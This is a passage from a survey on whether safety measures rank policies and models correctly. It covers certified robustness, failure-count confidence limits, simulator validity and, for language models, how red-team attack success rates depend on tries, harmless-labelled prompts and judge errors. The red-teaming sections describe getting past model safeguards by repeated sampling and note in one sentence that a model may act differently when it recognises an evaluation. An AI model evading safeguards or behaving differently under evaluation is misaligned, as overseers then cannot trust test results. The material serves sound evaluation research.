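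Anisimov and colleagues therefore use the surrogate only as a threshold. They compute a box of network weights around the old policy in which the surrogate is provably high enough, and they move the weights back into the box whenever a training update takes them outside it. After retraining in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice with holes in it, their policies were safe in every critical state and every episode of the old task. Ordinary retraining left policies safe in 88% of critical states but only 10% of episodes.

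In a second game, Poisoned Apple, policies retrained in the ordinary way acted safely in 93% of critical states on average, yet every episode was safe. The policies presumably never reached the states where they would have acted unsafely. On the old task they did no more harm than the certified policies, though some could not have earned a certificate.

### A bound that penalises any change

Another way to certify a new policy is to limit how much it differs from one with a known safety record. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts with an upper bound ε on the old policy's probability of violating a safety rule during an episode. If the new policy never makes any action more than α times as likely as the old one did, any sequence of T steps is at most αᵀ times as likely as before. The same limit applies to the whole set of unsafe sequences, so the new policy's probability of a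 violation is at most ε × αᵀ.

The bound does not depend on whether the change made the policy safer. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.5 at every step, and retraining raises this to 0.55. The largest ratio is 1.1, so over 50 steps the bound grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. An old bound of 0.1% becomes 11.7%. But if braking is always the safer choice, the car's real risk has fallen. Retraining it to brake with probability 0.45 would give the same bound, because *not* braking would then be 1.1 times as likely.

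The old policy also always ranks first. Because probabilities sum to 1, any change to it makes some action more likely and raises α above 1. Ranking by this bound therefore amounts to ranking policies by how closely they resemble the old one.

Cloete and colleagues explain that the bound is loose because it counts more probability than can exist. With α = 1.1, it allows every action 1.1 times its old probability at once, so the probabilities at each step add up to 110%. This excess compounds over the episode.

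One test of the bound used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Episodes lasted only 21 steps because longer ones would have made the bound useless sooner. The old policy's bound was 0.009. At α = 1.2 the formula gives 0.41, and by about 1.25 it reaches 1, which rules nothing out. Over the same range, limits computed from 1,000 test runs stayed near 0.025.

The two policies compared at α = 100 were very different. One had learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the hazard, and the ratio limit was imposed only afterwards. Its average path crossed the hazard, and it broke the rule far more often than at small values of α. The other had learned with the ratio limit in place, and its test-run limit was still about 0.025. The ratio bound was 1 for both policies, so it could not distinguish between them.

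### How a finer grid can change the order

The slack in some certificates comes from combining worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose an unknown number θ between 0 and 1 affects every policy's return. The best possible return is 10θ + 0.5, policy A earns 10θ, and policy B earns 7θ + 0.5. A's loss is always 0.5, while B's loss is 3θ, which can be as high as 3.

A crude bound subtracts the policy's lowest return from the highest value of the best possible return, 10.5. The lowest return is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the bound is 10.5 for A and 10 for B, and B ranks first. But the best possible return reaches 10.5 only at θ = 1, while the policies' lowest returns occur only at θ = 0.

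Song and Marrero reduce this slack by dividing the range of unknown values into cells, bounding the loss within each cell and taking the largest result. For the two invented policies, equal cells give:

| Number of cells | Bound for A | Bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.07 |
| True worst loss | 0.5 | 3 |

With a loss limit of 1, A is safe, but an evaluator would reject it even with ten cells, because its upper bound is 1.5. With a hundred cells, the evaluator would accept it. The bounds already rank the two policies correctly with two cells, but an evaluator who saw only the bounds wouldn't know that. With ten cells, the evaluator can prove the order is correct by computing B's loss at θ = 1. That loss is 3, which is above A's upper bound, so A has the smaller worst-case loss.

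In their procedure, splitting a cell never worsens a policy's bound. But they split only cells whose bounds exceed the loss limit, which suits a pass-or-fail test better than a ranking. If an evaluator adds equal cells only until each policy passes a limit of 6, A passes with two cells and a bound of 5.5, and B passes with three cells and a bound of 5.33. B then ranks first again because it needed more cells to pass.

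The slack can be large in realistic problems. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Song and Marrero took ten possible patient models and put a separate interval around each reward and probability, wide enough to cover all ten models. A certificate that bounded the best return and the policy's return separately could not certify any loss limit below 26.41. Yet one policy lost less than 4.45 under each of the ten models. Exact checking would remove the slack, but they prove it is NP-hard for intervals of this kind, so it can be too slow for large problems.

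### Certificates compared with attacks

Research on image classifiers directly compares certificates with observed failures. An attacker may change each pixel slightly to make the network mislabel an image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed change can cause a wrong label. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still labels correctly under a particular attack. The network's true robustness lies between the two, since a better attack might cause more wrong labels and a better verifier might certify more images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

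*CTBENCH* (2024) reports both figures for networks trained by five methods to recognise handwritten digits. PGD training trains the network to give the right labels under attack. The other four methods train on computed bounds or on deliberately tightened versions of them. In this test, each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range.

| Training method | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
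|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% | 98.23% | 98.21% |

The last four networks rank in the same order by certified accuracy and by accuracy under attack. That order is proved for these images, because each network's certified accuracy is higher than the next one's accuracy under attack. But the differences are tiny. IBP and CROWN-IBP are separated by at least 0.03 percentage points, or three images in 10,000, and a new set of images could easily reverse their order.

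The PGD network ranks first under attack but last by certified robustness. Its certified score of about zero comes from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. The score therefore reflects the verifier's running time more than the network's robustness. The network's true robustness could be anywhere from near zero to 98.97%, so neither ranking can be confirmed.

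*CROP* (2021) applies certificates to policies that act over many steps. It adds random noise to what the policy observes and averages the resulting value of each action. If the best action's average value exceeds the runner-up's by enough, no disturbance below a certain size can change the choice. This certifies the averaged policy, which may behave differently from the original. For total reward, the most precise version searches every sequence of actions that a disturbance of a given size could cause and reports the lowest total. This method requires an environment that is not random.

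In the Atari games Freeway and Pong, the ranking of training methods by certificate "largely matches" earlier results under attack. For some methods, the certified reward equalled the reward under a real attack over a wide range of attack strengths, so the certificate had no slack there. Other methods earned equal rewards under attack but had very different certificates. *CROP* presents this as evidence that certification matters, since an attack may miss a weakness. But the same pattern would appear if the certificates were looser for some methods than for others. Finding out which explanation is right would take a stronger attack or a tighter certificate.

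What the certificate covers also matters. A driver that ignored its sensors and always accelerated would have perfect certified robustness to sensor noise, because no disturbance could change its action. The certificate for total reward avoids rating this driver highly, but only if the reward penalises crashes.

### Do certificates reward policies for being easy to verify?

They do, and for many training methods this is deliberate. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal of certified training as producing networks "amenable to certification". It also notes that networks trained against attacks usually resist them well but have low certified accuracy.

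Their main subject is a strange result about the tightness of *relaxations*, which verifiers use to replace the exact range of values inside a network with a simpler range that contains it. The loosest common relaxation, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks only the lowest and highest value at each point. If x lies between 0 and 1, IBP puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. On an ordinary network, tighter relaxations certify far more images than IBP.

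Training with a tighter relaxation can lower certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same digit-recognition network with each relaxation, then certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it. IBP reached 86.8% certified accuracy, compared with 70.2% for the tightest relaxation. IBP came first in five of their six comparisons across datasets and network designs.

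Their explanation is that tighter relaxations can make the training objective jump or bend sharply as the weights change, which makes it harder to train the network by small adjustments. They prove that with perfect optimisation, a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well. In practice, IBP is easier to optimise, and training with it produces networks on which its simple bounds are tight. A certified score therefore depends partly on how well the network suits the verifier.

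Later work has weakened the paradox without removing the preference for verifiable networks. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the training objective so that tight relaxations become usable. It also observes that the leading methods, including SABR and TAPS, shrink IBP's bounds during training until they are no longer valid. In the digit test above, both methods beat IBP on certified accuracy and on accuracy under attack. Training with invalid bounds thus worked better than training with valid ones, although the final certificate still needs a valid bound.

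One can reasonably prefer a policy that is easy to verify. Someone who expects determined attackers may care more about a proven limit on errors than about how well a policy withstood one attack. In the digit test, the IBP network makes at most 174 errors per 10,000 images under any allowed attack. The PGD network makes at least 103, and nobody has ruled out that it could make nearly 10,000.

But on unaltered images, the IBP network makes 113 errors per 10,000 and the PGD network makes 53. An evaluator who ranked the two by certificate would choose the network that makes about twice as many mistakes in ordinary use.

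## Do failure counts and attack success rates show which system is safer?

Counting failures in test runs avoids many of the earlier problems, because the evaluator runs the policy directly instead of inferring a reward or reweighting old records. But a count from a limited number of runs still needs a confidence limit, which depends on how much the policy was tested as well as how safe it is.

### Unequal numbers of test runs

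The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the failure rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures in n runs, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. *CORE-RL* uses this limit because simpler ones based on a normal curve are unreliable for rates near 0 or 1. The simplest normal-curve limit is zero after any test with no failures, even one with only ten runs.

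Suppose two drivers have these records:

| Driver | Runs | Collisions | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| B | 5,000 | 20 | 0.40% | 0.58% |

Ranking by the limit puts B first, although only B has had a collision. B's limit is lower only because B had more runs. With 300 runs, B would probably have had about one collision and a limit of about 1.6%, so A would have ranked first. A would also rank first if it completed about 515 runs without a collision.

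The ranking may still be right, though. A driver as dangerous as B would get through 300 runs without a collision about 30% of the time, so A's clean record is weak evidence that A is safer. The limit depends on both how often a driver fails in testing and how uncertain the evaluator is about its true failure rate. Penalising uncertainty makes sense in a pass-or-fail check, but in a ranking it favours the developer who can pay for more tests.

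Giving every policy the same number of runs removes this problem. The upper limit then rises with each extra failure, so ranking policies by upper limit gives the same order as ranking them by failure count.

### Rare failures

Equal testing takes many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a simulated four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs on uneven ground. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and about 280,000 to see 100. Even showing that another policy was no worse would take about 8,400 runs without a failure.

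They reduced the number of runs needed with a form of importance sampling, testing risky terrain more often and giving each failure there less weight. In about 120,000 runs, ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy. With risky terrain sampled more often, the original policy failed and an improved one succeeded in 681 runs, and the reverse happened in 335. After weighting, the estimated failure rates were 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy and 1.47 in 10,000 for the improved one.

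The method can misrank policies because the model that scores terrain for the tests also guided the improved policy's training and determines when a specially trained policy takes over during each run. If the model wrongly scores some terrain as safe, the policy gets less practice there and the evaluator tests that terrain less often. When risk-based sampling is active, such terrain can come up only about a hundredth as often as it would under even sampling. As with importance sampling from recorded data, most batches of tests would then miss failures on that terrain and make the policy look safer than it is.

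Real robots allow far fewer runs. He and colleagues tested a robot arm in 50 weighted trials, which carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3% to 6.6%). The intervals overlap slightly, but because both policies faced the same scenes, a paired test could give clearer evidence of which fails less often.

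Failure counts can also include harmless outcomes. For the four-legged robot, the count includes getting stuck and running out of time as well as falls and hard collisions. A policy that often stops safely could therefore have a higher failure rate than one that occasionally crashes.

### Adding task failures to safety failures

*CORE-RL* counts an episode as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if the total safety cost exceeds a budget, set at 100 in the main tests. It combines the two criteria to catch policies that avoid safety violations by ending the episode early.

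The tests compared four policies in each of three simulated tasks. Two were trained with the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, and two with versions of those algorithms that penalise safety costs. Without disturbance, ranking the policies by the combined count gave almost the same order as ranking them by safety failures alone. The only difference was that the two policies trained with penalties swapped places in one task, where their safety failure rates were nearly equal (2.0% and 2.1%).

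Disturbances changed the order much more. The table shows results for a robot that has to reach a goal, with random noise added to its sensors and movements. Each policy had 10,000 runs.

| Policy | Safety failures | Task failures | Either | Place by safety | Place by combined count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with penalty | 15% | 63% | 68% | 1 | 3 |
| PPO with penalty | 17% | 75% | 79% | 2 | 4 |
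| TRPO | 22% | 22% | 38% | 3 | 1 |
| PPO | 24% | 34% | 48% | 4 | 2 |

The order reverses in four of the six pairs. The confidence limits on the combined rates are only about one percentage point above the observed rates, so sampling error doesn't explain the reversals. The policies that reach the goal more often rank higher on the combined count, even though they break the safety budget more often.

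The same happened in a driving task when the car's controls responded five steps late. PPO with the penalty exceeded the safety budget in 3.7% of runs, compared with 12.4% for ordinary PPO. But the penalized version also failed the task in 12.7% of runs, while ordinary PPO never did, so its combined failure rate was higher (16.3% against 12.4%).

Counting only safety failures can be just as misleading. In a third task, a simulated four-legged "ant" has to move without going too fast. Ordinary PPO exceeded the safety budget in 98% of undisturbed runs. With a little sensor noise, that rate fell to zero, while task failures rose from 16% to 86%. The ant presumably stopped or fell before it could exceed the budget, so safety failures alone would make the noise look like a safety improvement.

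Reporting both counts is better than choosing one. The combined count weights an unfinished task the same as a safety violation, which is a value judgement, like the choice of feature units in the driving task. The choice of safety budget is another. For TRPO with the penalty, the average upper limit in the goal task under small bounded disturbances was 47.5% with a budget of 25 and 3.3% with a budget of 100. These results describe particular policies, since each algorithm produced only one per task.

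### Repeated problems and related prompts

Confidence limits from counts assume that the runs are independent. Tests of language models often break this assumption because they reuse the same problems or build many prompts from one template.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied rules for deciding whether a language model should give or withhold its answer to a maths problem. One rule is to solve the problem several more times and give the answer only if enough of the new solutions agree with it. Five versions of a model each attempted the same 500 problems. Together they produced 2,331 usable answers, 99 of which were wrong. When one version got a problem wrong, the others were more likely to get it wrong too (the correlation between errors on the same problem was 0.45).

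A standard correction divides the number of answers by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of answers per problem and ρ is the correlation. Here m is about 4.7, so the design effect is about 2.6, and the 2,331 answers carry as much information as roughly 880 independent ones. Lee and colleagues corrected more directly by counting each problem only once. This raised every upper limit they reported on the share of wrong answers given, but it didn't change the order of the limits.

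That is reassuring for rankings, but it probably depends on the rules having been tested on the same pool of answers. The correction can change the order if one system's prompts are more closely related than another's. Suppose system A has no failures on 1,000 prompts, made up of 25 variants of each of 40 templates, and system B has none on 600 unrelated prompts. If the evaluator treats all the prompts as independent, the limits are 0.30% for A and 0.50% for B, so A ranks first. With a correlation of 0.1 within each template, A's prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, so its limit rises to about 1% and B ranks first.

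Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this correction is only a rough guide for failure counts and recommends modelling the correlation directly. The beta-binomial, one such model, gives A a limit of about 0.6%, and B ranks first with either correction.

### What an attack success rate measures

Evaluators test whether a language model can be made to misbehave by sending it harmful requests, often altered to get past its safeguards. The *attack success rate* is usually the share of requests for which at least one attack works. A human or another model, called the *judge*, decides whether a response counts as a successful attack.

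As with image classifiers, a better attack might succeed where these failed, so if the judge is right, the success rate is a lower limit on what the best possible attacker could achieve with those requests. How far it falls below that depends on how good the search was. Suppose the best attacker could succeed on 40% of requests to system A and 80% of requests to system B. If a team finds attacks for 35% on A but only 20% on B, perhaps because it knows A better, B will wrongly look safer.

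Evaluators can check the search by running it on a *positive control*, a model known to have the harmful capability. Kaur points out that they also need to know how often the search succeeds against an acceptable model. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one (90% versus 10%). If a second campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model (15% versus 10%). Five independent failures of the second campaign would be weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one failure of the first.

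The campaigns have to be independent for this to work. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last response has run one campaign, not 100. Even with a good control, the results can mislead if the model recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves differently.

### The number of tries

Which of two systems ranks as safer can also depend on how many times the attacker tries each prompt. Suppose each attempt on model A has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure, whatever the prompt. Model B always fails on 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one failure.

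| Tries per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

A looks safer up to five tries, and B looks safer from six onwards. Both results are correct, but they apply to different situations. If 1,000 people each send one prompt, A fails about 10 times and B about 50 times. If one person tries every prompt 100 times, A fails on most of them and B on only 5%. The evaluator has to decide which situation matters before comparing the rates.

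In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the quantities behind the rates to be worth comparing. They liken a violation to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. The second, *measurement validity*, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

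Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the other was scored on a single response. If a request has even a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The method with the higher rate may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

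Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether repetition alone could produce harmful responses. They took 160 unaltered requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to one of the models that had looked safest in that study. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. The best attack method in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of elaborate attacks could come from repeated tries.

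An attack's average success rate on one try doesn't predict its rate over many. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same models under 49 output settings. The one-try rate stayed near 20% under most of them, but the rate over 49 tries varied a lot. Under some settings, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, which barely changes the one-try average but greatly raises the rate over many tries.

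Published results don't always show how many tries failed. Kaur describes a report by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude 2 model gave harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't include the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes cause a failure (1.2%, 95% interval 0.3% to 3.1%), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what matters to someone who asks once.

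### Harmless prompts and unreliable judges

Attack success rates can rank two systems wrongly even when both are measured with the same number of tries, partly because some requests labeled harmful aren't. The 160 requests just mentioned include a question about how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break the relevant usage policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. A system that answers such questions helpfully gets a worse score than one that refuses them, even if it is no more dangerous.

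The judge's errors can also differ between systems. If the judge correctly flags a share t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a system with a true success rate α has an expected measured rate of

tα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Working backwards from these figures gives the judge's error rates:

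| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses flagged | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

These error rates can reverse a large true difference. If A's true rate were 70%, its measured rate would be 58%, so it would still look safer than B, with a true rate of 50%, and testing more prompts wouldn't correct the order.

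This can happen with real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each system. If t and f are known, reversing the formula gives an estimate of the true rate, (measured rate − f)/(t − f).

Repeated tries make false alarms distort the measured success rate much more, because even one false alarm counts as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would have a measured success rate of 63% after 100 tries per prompt, the same as model A in the earlier example. An evaluator who reports rates over many tries should therefore check the flagged responses.

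### What a clean result can prove

Kaur calculates that finding no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of eight test sets Kaur reviewed, the limit is 0.14%. If two models both have no failures, ranking them by these limits only shows which one was tested on more prompts.

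The rarer the harm, the weaker the evidence from a test with no failures. The table gives the chance that a model passes with no failures and the number of prompts needed to reduce that chance to about 5%.

| True harm rate | Clean on 520 prompts | Clean on 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

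For common harms, a test with no failures is strong evidence of a lower harm rate. Having no failures on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Even one failure would still favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times. But having no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

A benchmark can be large enough to show that two models' harm rates are each below some limit but too small to show which model is safer. Kaur estimates that a test with 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

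These calculations apply only to the kinds of prompts in the test. A model could pass a test in English but fail often in another language, and more English prompts would not reveal those failures. Kaur compared two attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is partly expected, since attacks should differ from ordinary use. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

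## How can a bound-based ranking be tested against observed harm?

An evaluator can test a ranking by running a few policies where a crash does little damage, counting the harm each one causes, and checking whether the bounds rank them in the same order. Brown and Niekum's driving task was a small test of this kind. Its three drivers were enough to expose a bad ranking, but only because one of them was very cautious.

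### Setting up the test

The evaluator needs a harm that someone can count, such as collisions per 100 steps, and a place where causing it is acceptable. That could be a simulator, a closed track, or a robot arm that handles foam blocks instead of glass. The rest of the test has four steps:

1. Choose the reference policies.
2. Fix every setting of the bound, including the feature list, the discount factor and the quantile.
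3. Let one person measure the harm while another computes the bounds, and keep their results apart until both have finished.
4. Compare the two orders, then repeat the test with new demonstrations or records.

The settings have to stay fixed because they can change the ranking. In the driving task, rescaling the collision feature was enough to correct it. An evaluator who had already seen the collision counts could try multipliers until the ranking looked right, but the resulting ranking would be weak evidence about the next set of drivers.

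In practice, an evaluator normally computes a bound once, so the share of repetitions in which the bound ranks the policies correctly would be more useful than the averages that Brown and Niekum reported.

### Choosing the reference policies

*Known-bad policies* should rank at the bottom, so a bound that ranks one higher has clearly failed. The do-nothing policies in the Atari tests exposed several failures this way. The most useful known-bad policies behave normally except for the harm they cause. The on-road policy was a good choice because it wandered across the lanes much as the demonstrator did. A policy that left the road at once would be easier to detect, so ranking it last would be weaker evidence that the bound works.

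The set also needs safe policies that behave oddly. The feature-count bound ranked right-safe, the safest driver, last, but it correctly ranked on-road above nasty. It would have passed the driving test if the test had included only bad drivers. Other overcautious policies might drive very slowly, leave huge gaps or stop whenever another car appears.

Real candidates usually differ much less than these extremes, so the set should include some *near-ties*, meaning plausible policies with similar harm. Near-ties take many runs to tell apart. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between collision rates of 1% and 2% requires about 2,300 runs of each policy, although sequential tests, which check results as they arrive, can reduce that number.

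It also helps to include policies from different training methods in the reference set. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies for each of ten simulated tasks and ran every policy 100 times to find its actual value. Two of their three training algorithms encourage a policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour, while the third, D4PG, does not. In the extreme cases, which involved a simulated humanoid, D4PG's value estimates ranked its policies best when they were actually the worst. These were estimates rather than bounds, but a reference set from a single algorithm could miss the same problem in a bound.

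A bound can also rank a small set of policies correctly by chance. A random ranking has a one in six chance of being correct with three policies, one in 24 with four, and one in 120 with five.

### Checking coverage separately

*Coverage*, how often a bound holds, needs its own check because a bound can rank policies correctly and still be too low for some of them. The value-at-risk bound may have been too low for the "nasty" policy.

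To check coverage, the evaluator recomputes the bound on many fresh sets of data and counts how often the true value crosses it. Twenty repetitions may be too few. A bound with 95% coverage would fail once in 20 repetitions on average, but a bound that claims 95% and has only 85% still has about an 18% chance of failing no more than once. In 200 repetitions, the 85% bound would fail about 30 times, compared with about 10 for a bound with 95% coverage.

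The evaluator has to measure coverage, or how often the bound holds, against the quantity that the bound limits, such as discounted loss, even when comparing the ranking with collisions. The evaluator should also report coverage for each policy. With 20 policies tested equally often, a bound could hold every time for 19 of them and never for the most harmful one, and overall coverage would still be 95%.

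### Scoring the order

The simplest score is the number of inverted pairs. *Kendall's correlation* converts this to a number between −1 and 1 by subtracting the number of inverted pairs from the number of correct ones and dividing by the total. The feature-count bound inverted two of the three pairs of drivers, so its Kendall correlation is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

*Spearman's correlation* uses the difference, d, between each policy's true place and its place by bound. If there are no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of policies. Right-safe was two places too low, and the other two drivers were each one place too high. The squared differences sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

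Paine and colleagues define *regret@k* as the gap between the best policy overall and the best of the k top-ranked policies. Measured in collisions, the feature-count bound has a regret@1 of 13.65, because it ranks on-road first, and on-road had 13.65 collisions while right-safe had none. Its regret@2 is also 13.65, so testing the top two policies and keeping the better one wouldn't have helped.

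Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that Spearman's correlation treats a swap of two nearly equal policies the same as a swap of two very different ones. They propose *mean maximum rank violation*, which takes the largest true difference between each policy and any other that the ranking puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the policies. For the feature-count bound, the largest differences are 42.75 collisions for right-safe, 13.65 for on-road and 42.75 for nasty, so the average is 33.05.

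A simpler way to weight inversions by harm is to add up the differences in harm for the inverted pairs and divide by the total for all pairs. In the driving task, the three differences are 13.65, 29.10 and 42.75. The table shows each score for every possible order of the three drivers.

| Order by bound, best first | Inverted pairs | Kendall | Spearman | Regret@1 | Mean maximum rank violation | Harm-weighted inversions |
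|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe, on-road, nasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Right-safe, nasty, on-road | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 19.4 | 34% |
| On-road, right-safe, nasty | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 13.65 | 9.1 | 16% |
| On-road, nasty, right-safe | 2 | −1/3 | −0.5 | 13.65 | 33.05 | 66% |
| Nasty, right-safe, on-road | 2 | −1/3 | −0.5 | 42.75 | 38.2 | 84% |
| Nasty, on-road, right-safe | 3 | −1 | −1 | 42.75 | 38.2 | 100% |

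The value-at-risk bound produced the ranking in the first row, and the feature-count bound produced the ranking in the fourth. Kendall's and Spearman's correlations don't distinguish the fourth row from the fifth, even though the fifth ranks a driver that tries to hit other cars as the best.

The harm-weighted score also has a weakness, because the two pairs that include nasty make up 84% of the total weight. Any bound that ranks nasty last therefore scores 16% or better, even if it ranks on-road above right-safe. Evaluators should report the score both with and without the known-bad policies.

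### Best choice or worst mistake?

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, give another reason to distrust Spearman's correlation. They compare two rankings of ten policies. The first reverses the best five and places the other five correctly. Its correlation is 0.76, even though it ranks the best policy fifth. The second places the best two correctly and reverses the other eight, so its first choice is right, but its correlation is −0.02. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov prefer regret@k, which is lower when a ranking has a good policy near the top.

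Regret@3 favors the ranking with the correct first choice. That is reasonable for someone who wants one good policy, but it can be the wrong preference for safety. This ranking places the worst policy third, so anyone who ran its top three on real roads would be running the most dangerous driver, even though regret@3 would be zero. The top three in the other ranking are truly the fifth, fourth and third best. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov warn that their own evaluation method, which focuses on the best result, has limited use where risk matters.

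An evaluator who plans to try several policies should therefore also report the greatest harm among the top k. For the feature-count bound with k = 2, this figure is 42.75 collisions. Yang and colleagues describe several other scores, including top-k precision, the share of the k truly best policies that appear in the ranking's top k. They argue for choosing the score first and then producing a ranking that does well on it.

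### Do simulators rank robots correctly?

Counting collisions in a simulator is useful only if the simulator ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests would. Researchers have checked this for robot arms by ranking policies in simulation and again on real hardware. These studies measure task success instead of harm and rank by simulated scores instead of bounds, but the same method can be used to compare a bound-based ranking with observed harm.

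*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) compared several low-effort evaluation methods with tests run by people. It covered six policies and five tasks, such as opening a drawer and folding a cloth, with 50 trials per policy on each task. Scores based on error on held-out demonstrations correlated negatively with real performance, so they tended to favor worse policies. A simulator did better but was unreliable. One policy did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a simulated sink but often succeeded with the real one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the simulator's flaws affect some policies more than others, which is the same problem as unequal slack.

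Their own system runs the trials on a real robot, with learned models that reset the scene and detect success. Its mean maximum rank violation was 0.015, on a scale where success rates run from 0 to 1, and it cut human time by more than 99%. During a long run of repeated tests, though, one policy's scores fell after about eight hours because the motors overheated. For the same reason, a policy tested in the evening could look worse than one tested that morning, and alternating between the policies avoids this.

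*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulator could identify the better of two policies. It compared a pair of policies on each of three tasks in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. The simulated ranking matched the real one in eight of nine comparisons. Random guessing would match at least eight only about 2% of the time. The simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average, so a simulator can be useful for ranking policies even when its success rates are inaccurate.

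The exception was the task of picking up and placing a cup. On the real robot, the first policy succeeded in 40% of trials and the second in 35%, while in simulation the rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. The robot results were 8 successes against 7, so one more success for the second policy would have produced a tie. The simulator may have ranked the policies incorrectly, or there may have been too few real trials to show the true order.

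Nishizawa and colleagues then damaged the simulated scenes, for example by cutting holes in the ceiling or rebuilding them from fewer images. In seven of the nine damaged versions, agreement fell to six or seven out of nine. One hole changed the result for a tape-placing task from 15 and 14 successes in 80 trials to 1 and 9. That difference was statistically significant but in the wrong direction, so more simulated trials would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

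They also tried to predict from image quality which rankings to trust. The best of five quality measures was right in 32 of 45 cases, but trusting every ranking would have been right in 35. For now, there seems to be no good substitute for comparing some rankings with real outcomes.

### How easy pairs inflate the score

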